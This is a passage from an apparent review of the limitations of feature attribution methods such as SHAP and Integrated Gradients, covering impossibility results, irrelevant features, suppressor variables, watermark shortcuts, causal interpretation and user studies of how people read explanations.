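- The feature varies continuously, and some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. One training case outside it can be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich. For each of the responses being compared, it includes models that respond that way near the case and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units, a very common type, meet this condition at moderate sizes.

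The proof generalises the table above. For any response near the case and any target attribution, one can build a model that depends only on the feature in question. The model has the chosen response near the case and a straight piece outside the neighbourhood, with its slope set so that the average output over the background equals the prediction minus the target. By linearity, the other features don't affect this feature's attribution, and by completeness the attribution equals the target. Every local response is therefore compatible with every attribution, and for any two responses there are two models, one with each response, that have the same attribution.

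Plain gradients are more reliable when the change to the input is small enough. The gradient at x = 0.8 is +1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, so a small increase in x raises f₁ and lowers f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients remain unreliable for arbitrarily small changes, because they depend on the model's output far from the input being explained. But gradients can mislead about larger changes. At x = 0.5, the gradient of f₂ is positive, yet raising x to 1 lowers the output from 0.77 to 0.60.

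### How often the inference goes wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often people would draw the wrong conclusion in practice. They take the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n fixed and the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. If x has a mean of 0 over the background data and xⁿ has a mean between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

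For example, let n be 2 and let x² average 0.6. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. When a = 1, the slope is +1 and the attribution is −0.6. The two have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test cases per network. Five datasets were tabular, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three contained images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. On the seven classification tasks, the networks were between 80 and 100 per cent accurate on average.

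To measure the true response to a feature, they made 20 copies of the case, shifted the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy. For images, they did this for a sample of ten pixels. They used the attributions to answer two questions:

- Is the output higher, on average, when the feature goes up than when it goes down? The rule was to answer yes if the attribution was above a threshold.
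- Does the output vary unusually strongly, by more than in 80 per cent of a reference sample? The rule was to answer yes if the absolute attribution was above a threshold.

Each rule was tested at 40 thresholds, and its rate of true positives was plotted against its rate of false positives. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the curves were close to the line for random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. Results were similar when a feature was shifted by between 1 and 50 per cent of its range.

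The rule for the first question puts SHAP at a disadvantage. Even for a linear model, a SHAP value has the same sign as the slope only when the feature is above its mean. If cases fall equally on both sides of the mean, a threshold on the raw attribution does no better than guessing, although dividing it by the feature's value minus the mean would always give the right answer. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse on tabular data with a baseline of zero than with each feature's minimum. After rescaling, zero was each feature's mean. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign would always be right for a linear model.

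The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every possible rule, including those that use the feature's value. The experiments show that a common way of using attributions fails on real networks, but not how well a better rule would do.

### Does the explanation rule anything out?

Bilodeau and colleagues study whether attributions can settle a specific question about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study whether an explanation rules out anything at all about the model's other predictions. In the version they revised in November 2026, the definition works as follows:

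1. Start with all the models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth.
2. Keep those that make the observed prediction for the case.
3. Of these, keep those that also have the observed explanation.

We then draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if step 3 has any chance of ruling out a combination of predictions for these cases that was still possible after step 2, and uninformative otherwise.

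In the example with one feature, the prediction is 0.8 and the attribution is +0.3, so the average output is 0.5. If the user knows that the model is a straight line, it must pass through 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.8 at x = 0.8. Only f₁ does, so the attribution determines every other prediction. If the model can have any number of straight pieces, the attribution is uninformative about the model's other predictions. A model can match any predictions proposed for a finite list of other cases and still average 0.5, because it can rise or fall between those cases.

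Under this definition, an explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is almost always zero. Observing a gradient of zero therefore rules out only trees with a split exactly at the case being explained. But such a split can be moved very slightly without changing the predictions on a finite sample, so the explanation is uninformative. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

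Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. Both results assume that the features are continuous and that every region of the feature space has nonzero probability.

The proof for unlimited depth uses the way interventional SHAP mixes the case's values with values from the background. The attributions depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact value with the case. With continuous features, a random sample will contain no such points. Suppose someone proposes a set of predictions for the sample. One can alter the tree to match them without changing any attribution:

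1. Leave the tree as it is at every point that shares a value with the case.
2. Put a tiny box around each sampled case, away from those points, and give it the proposed prediction.
3. Change the output in one more box so that the tree's average returns to its original value.

This argument fails when the tree's depth is limited, because each box needs extra splits. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, the regions where its output is constant. Günther and colleagues choose a sample whose predictions require all 2ᴷ leaves and force the tree to output a single value, v, across a region with more than half of the total probability. If v is high enough, the tree's average exceeds the one implied by the SHAP values, and no leaf is left to lower it. The attributions therefore rule out a combination of predictions that the prediction for the original case alone allowed.

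A tree of depth 1, for example, has one split and two possible outputs. Suppose it returns 0.8 at x = 0.8, with an attribution of +0.3. Its average output is then 0.5, so its other output must be below 0.5. The prediction at x = 0.1 could be 0.8 or anything from about −2.2 to 0.425, but it couldn't be 0.6 or 1. Without the attribution, any number would have been possible.

The positive attribution also implies that raising x cannot raise such a tree's prediction. Because 0.8 is the higher of the two outputs, a larger x either leaves the prediction at 0.8 or lowers it, whereas a positive attribution is usually taken to mean that a larger x would raise it.

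SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each feature's term can be an arbitrarily deep tree. The attribution correctly gives the feature's term minus its mean, but only at the feature's value in the input being explained. A deep tree can jump to a different output at the next value.

Dependence between features can also make SHAP uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider models that are constant on each square of a grid and have an average output of zero. SHAP is uninformative for these models when two features always have the same value, because changing the outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur can produce the required attributions without changing any real prediction.

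### More cases and the demand for certainty

People often pool attributions to learn about a whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that, for trees of unlimited depth, SHAP remains uninformative in their sense after any finite number of explanations. They acknowledge that this may seem surprising because pooling is so common.

A dependence plot for f₂ with 200 cases would show a clear fall to the right of x = 0.6, and an analyst would be right to believe it. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it is about what an explanation rules out with certainty, and an arbitrarily deep tree could behave differently between any two plotted cases. By the same standard, 200 observed predictions from such a tree don't rule out any prediction for a new case.

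People learn from plots because they expect trained models to be less erratic than this. That expectation is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about the model and doesn't come from the attributions. Günther and colleagues suggest that future research extend their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability.

For f₂, the plot of attributions also adds little to a plot of the predictions. Because f₂ has only one feature, each attribution is the prediction minus 0.5, so the two plots have the same shape. Attributions are more useful with several features, because they separate one feature's share from the rest, but then the earlier problems with interactions apply.

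### Irrelevant features with nonzero attributions

Another objection to SHAP comes from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one minimal sufficient set contains it, and irrelevant otherwise.

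In one small example, a model has three features that are each 0 or 1. It returns x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The only minimal set of features that guarantees this output when fixed is x₁ and x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant. But x₃ has a SHAP value of +1/8 when the background is all eight combinations, equally weighted. This value comes from how fixing x₃ changes the model's expected output.

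| Known features | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Learning x₃ raises the expected output by 0.25 if nothing else is known or if only x₂ is known, but has no effect once x₁ is known. The first two cases have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so the SHAP value of x₃ is 0.25 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/8. The SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ are −1/4 and −3/8.

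A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of 0. When all three features are 1, the output is 1, and the two minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. All three features are therefore relevant, but x₁ has a SHAP value of 0.

The running example, f = 2.2a + 4bc at a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, has the same problem. Fixing a and c guarantees the prediction of 2.2, so b is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is +0.5.

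These errors can also affect rankings. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four features in which, for one prediction, the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value is irrelevant and the other three are relevant. An analyst who started with the top-ranked feature would be examining the only one that has no role in guaranteeing or changing that prediction.

All of these examples use exact SHAP values, so sampling error doesn't explain their results. Huang and Marques-Silva found that approximation adds further errors. They compared the SHAP software's rankings with exact rankings for 3,200 cases from six datasets, and the software ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 cases.

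As an alternative, they suggest ranking features by how often each appears in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses a simpler score, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. The paper applies this score to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. In the example with output 0, the score would be 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃.

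These scores correctly give irrelevant features zero, but the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether raising a feature's value would raise or lower the prediction.

### Replies in defence of SHAP

A defender of SHAP can reply that the attributions correctly answer a different question, namely why a prediction differs from the average. In the logical example, the average output is 0.5, and learning only that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.75. The attribution of +1/8 reflects this increase, which the values of x₁ and x₂ outweigh. Likewise, +0.3 is correct for both f₁ and f₂ because each prediction is 0.3 above its model's average. Caraker and colleagues similarly say that their impossibility theorem for rankings is not a criticism of SHAP, because SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley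 values.

If this reply is right, the numbers are correct, but we can't infer from them how the model will respond. Readers may expect more from SHAP than that. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier claims that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of zero. The Shapley formula guarantees this only if learning the feature never changes the expected prediction, whichever other features are known. In the example, x₃ determines the output whenever x₁ is 0, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though x₃ can't change the output for the input being explained.

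Defenders of attributions can also argue that the worst cases may be rare. This partly answers the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because training may seldom produce the models that make it true. Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice anyway, though the crude decision rule weakens that evidence.

The argument is less convincing against the logical objection. In the three-feature model, four of the eight cases have an irrelevant feature with a nonzero SHAP value. Any model in which one feature determines whether another matters can do this. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem, some models have such problems.

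That proof doesn't show how common the problems are among trained models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that they occur in practical decision trees. It also points out that computing exact SHAP values isn't feasible for many of the complex classifiers used in practice, so the problems can't be counted directly in those models.

A third reply is that users often know something about the model, which can supply the information that attributions lack. Günther and colleagues find that SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients once there is a limit on how fast they can change. A gradient is also informative if the provider guarantees that it stays nearly constant within a stated distance of the case. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend that providers publish such information along with the explanation.

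How much this helps depends on how tight the limit is. A boosted model that adds up 1,000 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 6,000. The proof for limited depth uses a sample with roughly as many cases as the tree has leaves, which could be 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. The attributions would still be informative by the definition, but nobody could use the information because the sample would be too large.

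Günther and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The criterion doesn't identify which conclusion an explanation supports, as the tree of depth 1 shows. They think uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong guess does little harm. They are more concerned about high-risk and legal uses, where people expect to rely on their conclusions.

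### Changing the input and querying the model

An analyst with access to the model can change the feature and run the model again instead of inferring the effect from attributions. For example, f₂ returns 0.7 at x = 0.9, so raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the output.

One query may be enough to answer a specific question, such as whether another $5,000 of income would get an applicant approved. To find the direction of a feature's effect over a range, Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 queries per feature, or about 200 for a case with ten features. Their SHAP estimates for tabular data used 500 sets of features and 100 background cases, or 50,000 queries per case. The direct test therefore took far fewer queries, and it was also more reliable.

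Showing that no change within a range has an effect takes more work, because the model could respond somewhere between the queried points. Bilodeau and colleagues solve this by assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. They query random points in the range and conclude that the model is sensitive if any output is higher than the starting value.

Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a feature, and the analyst wants to detect a rise of 0.01 when the feature increases by up to 0.05. If the output rises by 0.01 at some point, it must be above its starting value within 0.01 on either side of that point. That stretch is 0.02 wide, so a random query falls in it with probability 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The probability that five queries all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The test gives no false positives for a model whose output stays at its starting value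 throughout the range.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the probability of a hit falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect the effect more than 90 per cent of the time. They also prove that when little is known about the model, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features, no matter how one chooses the queries.

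The estimate of 20,000 queries assumes that the response is not at the edge of the range. If the output rises only near the corner where all ten features have increased by the full 0.05, half of each stretch lies outside the range. The probability of a hit is then 0.2¹⁰, and the same random search would need about 22 million queries. A single query at the corner would find the effect, so an analyst should test the extreme values as well as random points.

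The analyst also has to decide which inputs should change together. If the analyst raises an applicant's income but leaves the debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the inputs may describe an impossible applicant, and the model's output may be of no interest. Changing both values consistently gives a more useful answer, but it no longer isolates the effect of income. The applicant usually can't run such tests, so the lender would have to run them and report the results.

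Attributions can help an analyst choose what to query first, as they did in the watermark experiment. But an analyst who wants to show that the model ignores certain features needs to test them too, even if their attributions are near zero. For the fourth model in the table at the start of this section, x has an attribution of exactly 0 at x = 0.8, but a single query at x = 0.9 shows that the output falls.

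## Drawing conclusions about the data and the world

An analyst can know exactly how a model responds to a feature and still be wrong about how that feature relates to the target, the real quantity the model is meant to predict. Models are trained to be accurate, and a feature can improve accuracy without causing the target or even being correlated with it.

### Suppressors

Suppose s and n are independent standard normal variables. The target is s, which nobody can measure directly. One feature is a noisy measurement, x₁ = s + n, and the other records only the noise, x₂ = n. For example, one microphone might pick up a speaker and a fan, while another picks up only the fan. The model f = x₁ − x₂ returns exactly s.

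Feature x₂ is unrelated to the target, so the best prediction from x₂ alone is 0 for every case, with a mean squared error of 1. But the model can't cancel the noise in x₁ without x₂. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor, because a model can use it to suppress irrelevant variation in another feature.

Both versions of SHAP give x₂ a substantial attribution. Under interventional SHAP, the attribution is the coefficient, −1, times the feature's deviation from its mean. This equals −n, which has a mean absolute value of 0.80. Under conditional SHAP, revealing x₂ first leaves the expected prediction at 0. Revealing it after x₁ moves the expected prediction from (s + n)/2 to s, a change of (s − n)/2. The attribution is the average of these two changes, (s − n)/4, which has a mean absolute value of 0.28.

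The interventional dependence plot of x₂ is a straight line with a slope of −1. An analyst can conclude that raising the x₂ input by 1, with x₁ unchanged, would lower the prediction by 1. The analyst would be wrong to conclude that the target tends to be low when n is high, or that reducing n would raise the target. A real change in n wouldn't affect even the prediction, because a louder fan adds the same amount to both inputs.

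Suppressors also occur in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. Age then gets an attribution, and a doctor might mistake it for a risk factor.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and how much carbohydrate they eat is unrelated to whether they have it. Given a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 87 per cent if the patient ate 40 units of carbohydrate, but only 1 per cent if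 the patient ate 80, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values for carbohydrate are therefore negative when intake is high, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

Testing each feature's association with the target separately would correctly give breakfast no importance, but it misses features that are informative only in combination. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a target that is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is heads. The two flips together determine the target, even though neither is associated with it on its own.

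Martin and Haufe instead modify the Shapley formula so that the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 130 artificially, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. The modified Shapley value for breakfast is therefore zero. But an analyst has to know which variables cause which to calculate this value.

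Measures based on accuracy don't solve the problem either. In the two-microphone example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and retraining without x₂ raises it to 0.5. Haufe and colleagues point out that methods therefore score better on deletion tests if they give suppressors high importance. Methods that do this include permutation importance, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients.

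### Salience and informativeness

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a model that distinguished photographs of horses from those of cars. The attributions highlighted a photographer's watermark, and the researchers found that it was more common in one class than in the other. This became a well-known example of attributions revealing a flaw in a dataset. Counting the watermarks confirmed the flaw, but it didn't show that the attributions had highlighted the watermark *because* it was informative.

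Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that explanation. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so it didn't help. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three kinds of image.

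The table shows average performance as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

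The networks trained on confounded images performed much worse when the watermark was no longer informative, so they had learned to use it. If attributions show what a model has learned, they should be much higher on the watermark for these networks than for those trained on balanced images.

Clark and colleagues calculated attributions with Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. They discarded the signs and divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all five methods, this ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Networks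 trained without any watermarked images gave the watermark the highest attributions.

An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, highlighted the watermark too. Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of brightness, so that darker pixels had higher numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks performed about as well. But for Gradient SHAP and one variant of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. A second study, which changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for every method except Deconvolution.

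These results are strong evidence that a bright patch on an attribution map doesn't prove a model has learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the attributions have little to do with the model. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a high attribution may partly reflect this. The reversal also suggests that the choice of baseline affected the attributions. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels larger attributions because their values are further from black. Clark and colleagues deliberately used each method's default settings, as many users do, and tested only one type of network.

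Discarding the signs may also have hidden a difference between the networks. In the earlier experiment with flowers, attributions towards "sunflower" did distinguish the model trained on watermarks from the ordinary one. That experiment used a different attribution method, so it doesn't contradict Clark and colleagues. As a control, an analyst who suspects a shortcut can train a second model on data without it and compare the two models' signed attributions on the same images.

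### Correct for what purpose?

Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether an attribution is correct without first stating its purpose. They consider three common purposes: finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change to get a better outcome. They argue that all three require at least what they call the statistical association property, meaning that a feature gets nonzero importance only if it is associated with the target. Any method that gives importance to x₂ lacks this property.

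Some critics fault the way researchers develop feature attribution methods. Researchers usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses, without defining the problem it should solve. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't define which features would be the correct ones to highlight. The algorithm's output is then the only definition of importance, so the output can't be wrong.

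*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares feature attributions with p-values. People often misinterpret p-values, but a statistician can correct the mistake because a p-value has a precise meaning. "Importance" has no such fixed meaning, as the disagreement between attribution methods shows.

Different people also need different information about the same model. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to remove unused features. A list of the features a model uses may be enough for the developer but not for the regulator. Suppose an aptitude test is biased against one group and a hiring model uses group membership to correct the scores.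 Group membership would get a large attribution, even though removing it would make the model less fair.

Their proposed remedy starts with asking users what they need to know and turning the answer into a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after these steps.

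The main reply is that explaining the model is a legitimate purpose in itself. Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that most explanations have this goal, and that a method for it should credit the features the model actually uses. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, even if the model is wrong about who repays loans. By this standard, the interventional attribution of −n for x₂ is correct.

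Finding faults in a model can also require information about suppressors. If the microphone that records the fan breaks and always returns 0, the prediction becomes s + n. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting 0. An engineer who had seen only features associated with the target would not know that the model depended on that microphone. The statistical association property therefore seems too strict for finding such faults, though it suits a search for risk factors.

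This reply is compatible with the demand for a stated purpose, because "explaining the model" is a purpose. But it means that a method can be correct for that purpose and misleading for another. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may care how a model behaves on impossible inputs, whereas a scientist is interested only in properties of the model that correspond to something real.

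### Attributions and causal effects

Features with very different causal relationships to the target can be equally useful to a model. The examples below come from Clark and colleagues and from Martin and Haufe.

| Feature's role | Example | Associated with the target? | Would changing it change the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mutation that raises the risk of a disease | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | A change in anatomy due to the disease | Yes | No |
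| Shares a cause with the target | The watermark of a photographer who mostly photographs dogs | Yes | No |
| Suppressor | Breakfast before a glucose test | No | No |

All four kinds of feature can improve predictions, so they can all get large attributions. The attributions don't show which kind a feature is. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes, for example, that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the target and another feature.

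The word "interventional" in interventional SHAP can be misleading, because the method intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the patient or economy they describe. Entering a lower glucose reading would lower a model's estimate of the probability of diabetes, but a drug that lowered the reading wouldn't cure the disease.

A cause can also have an attribution of zero. In the hospital example from Michiels and colleagues, obesity could cause heart attacks through its effect on heart rate, yet get an interventional attribution of zero for a model that uses only heart rate.

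Random assignment is the clearest way to link association with causation. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is associated with an outcome if and only if it has a causal effect, given three assumptions:

- Randomisation: the value each case gets is independent of how that case would turn out under any of the possible values.
- Consistency: the outcome observed for a case is the one that its assigned value would produce.
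- Positivity: every value under consideration has some chance of being assigned.

SHAP values can be interpreted causally if researchers randomise all the features independently and the model correctly gives the expected outcome for every combination. Each v(S) is then the average outcome that would result from setting the features in S to their values in the case being explained. A SHAP value is therefore a weighted average of causal effects, but it may differ from the effect of changing the feature in that case. For example, in f = 2.2a + 4bc, b gets an attribution of +0.5 when c = 0, although changing b then has no effect.

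Most datasets don't come from such experiments. An analyst then has to supply a causal diagram from outside knowledge, which observational data alone generally can't confirm, and usually has to assume that no unmeasured variable affects both a feature and the target. Causal Shapley values use such a diagram to calculate how the model's prediction would change if someone changed the real quantities behind its inputs. As Raskutti and colleagues define them, these values describe the prediction, so a claim about the outcome itself also needs evidence that the model would stay accurate after such a change.

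### From a model to a scientific conclusion

A scientist can avoid many of these errors by deciding what to estimate before looking at any attributions. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant", and x₂ in the two-microphone example shows how much the choice of meaning matters.

| Question about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the model's output depend on this input? | Yes |
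| Is it associated with the target by itself? | No |
| Does it add information about the target once x₁ is known? | Yes |
| Would the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes, from 0 to 0.5 |
| Would changing the noise change the target? | No |

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a procedure that starts from the scientific question:

1. State the question as a quantity that depends on the features and the target.
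2. Check that a perfect predictor would be enough to calculate it, perhaps with some knowledge of how the features are distributed.
3. Define the calculation that turns a model into an answer.
4. Estimate the answer from the trained model and the available data.
5. Estimate the uncertainty, including the error from using an imperfect model.

They illustrate it with data from Portuguese schools, asking how pupils' expected grade in mathematics varies with their grade in Portuguese. A neural network predicts the mathematics grade from all the available features, with a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. They then average the network's predictions among pupils with the same Portuguese grade. The average rises clearly with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20. Outside that range there are few pupils and the confidence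 intervals are wide, mainly because networks trained on different samples give different predictions.

The same calculation gives the right answer for x₂. Among cases with any given value of x₂, the average prediction is 0, so the curve is flat, which is correct for a feature unrelated to the target. The interventional dependence plot has a slope of −1 because it shows how the model's prediction changes when only x₂ changes. Neither curve shows whether the relation is causal, and Freiesleben and colleagues say that their procedure supports only conclusions about association. Its confidence intervals also assume that the learning algorithm is right on average, which nobody can test.

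After fixing the quantity, the scientist should test the claim on data not used to train the model or suggest the claim. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for such tests, distinguishes between claims about one trained model, a learning algorithm and the population. Testing a claim about one model requires only a test set, but testing a claim about the algorithm usually requires retraining on several samples, because equally good models can rank features differently. Testing many features also produces false positives. If the scientist tests 20 irrelevant features, each at the 5 per cent level, one will appear relevant on average.

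Held-out data from the same source can contain the same flaws as the training data. The networks trained on confounded photographs scored 0.92 on new photographs with the same bias, and the problem appeared only when Clark and colleagues changed how often watermarks occurred. A sample from another hospital or photographer is therefore a better test than a random tenth of the original dataset.

A scientist can easily gather further evidence by checking whether each important feature is associated with the target. The check should be able to detect curved relationships, which a correlation coefficient can miss. A feature that the model uses but that has no association with the target may be a suppressor. It may also be part of an interaction, like the two coin flips, so the scientist should test combinations of features before dismissing it.

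Evidence that doesn't depend on the model is better still. In the particle physics study described earlier, numerical scans of the physical theory confirmed the range of parameter ratios that the attributions had indicated. But practitioners often skip even basic checks. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5 per cent of respondents either hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

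Experiments provide the best evidence for causal claims, but their results also need a suitable comparison. Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and record how the cell's other genes respond. A model trained on the results can seem to have learned what each gene does when it has learned only how cells react to being disturbed. A researcher can check for this by comparing the model with one that makes the same prediction whichever gene the biologists targeted. Even a real response to one gene may travel through others, so a gene that affects a disease-related gene in the experiment may have no direct effect on it.

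## Testing what people conclude from attributions

People can draw false conclusions from accurate attributions. In the running example, f = 2.2a + 4bc at a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, a reader might wrongly conclude from b's attribution of +0.5 that setting b to 0 would lower the prediction. Researchers measure how often people make such mistakes by showing them explanations and asking questions with known answers.

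### Four ways to measure understanding

One method is to show people an explanation and a statement, and ask whether the statement is true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. For example, they might see only a bar chart of the example model's mean absolute attributions, which are 1.1 for a and 1.0 each for b and c.

| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Feature a has a larger mean absolute attribution than b | True |
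| Feature c has the longest bar | False |
| Raising b raises the prediction in every case | Cannot infer |
| The model multiplies b by c | Cannot infer |

The last statement is true of the model, but someone who answers "true" has still over-interpreted the chart, because a model that doesn't multiply anything could produce the same bars.

An online study with 200 participants and four types of explanation found that 68 per cent correctly judged what global feature importance stated. But easily understood explanations also led people to infer things the explanations didn't contain, and people tended to be overconfident in these inferences. An analyst therefore can't assume that people will interpret a clear chart correctly.

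In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a case. This can be too easy if they see signed attributions that satisfy completeness, because adding these to the average prediction gives the output. Someone could do this for every case without learning anything about how the model uses its features. In a harder version, the explanation is hidden during the test, so people have to apply what they learned from earlier cases.

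Researchers can also ask people to describe the model's rule in their own words, or to rate how well they understand it. A description can reveal that someone made a correct prediction using the wrong rule, although some people may know a rule they can't put into words. A rating measures only how well people think they understand the rule.

These measures can also test different kinds of understanding. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* distinguishes understanding the task's decision boundary, the model's decision boundary and the model's errors. A doctor might know which patients have a disease without knowing which patients a model would diagnose with it, or when the model is wrong.

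### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a model less well when its explanations are less accurate. Earlier studies compared attribution methods whose pictures also differed in appearance and complexity, so they couldn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

Baer and colleagues generated curves that each contained a peak or a valley, which determined whether the curve belonged to class A or class B. The rest of each curve was a random walk with peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part that mattered, without showing whether it was a peak or a valley. Instead of training a model, the researchers simulated an AI that always followed the rule, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap should highlight.

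They assigned 200 people to four groups and shifted the heatmaps sideways by a different amount for each group. The highlighted area covered the whole peak or valley in one group, and 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it in the others. Participants practised on 20 curves, with feedback on the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They could see the heatmaps throughout. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50 per cent.

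| Correctness of the heatmaps | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Reducing correctness from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, which the researchers defined as a further loss of less than 10 points.

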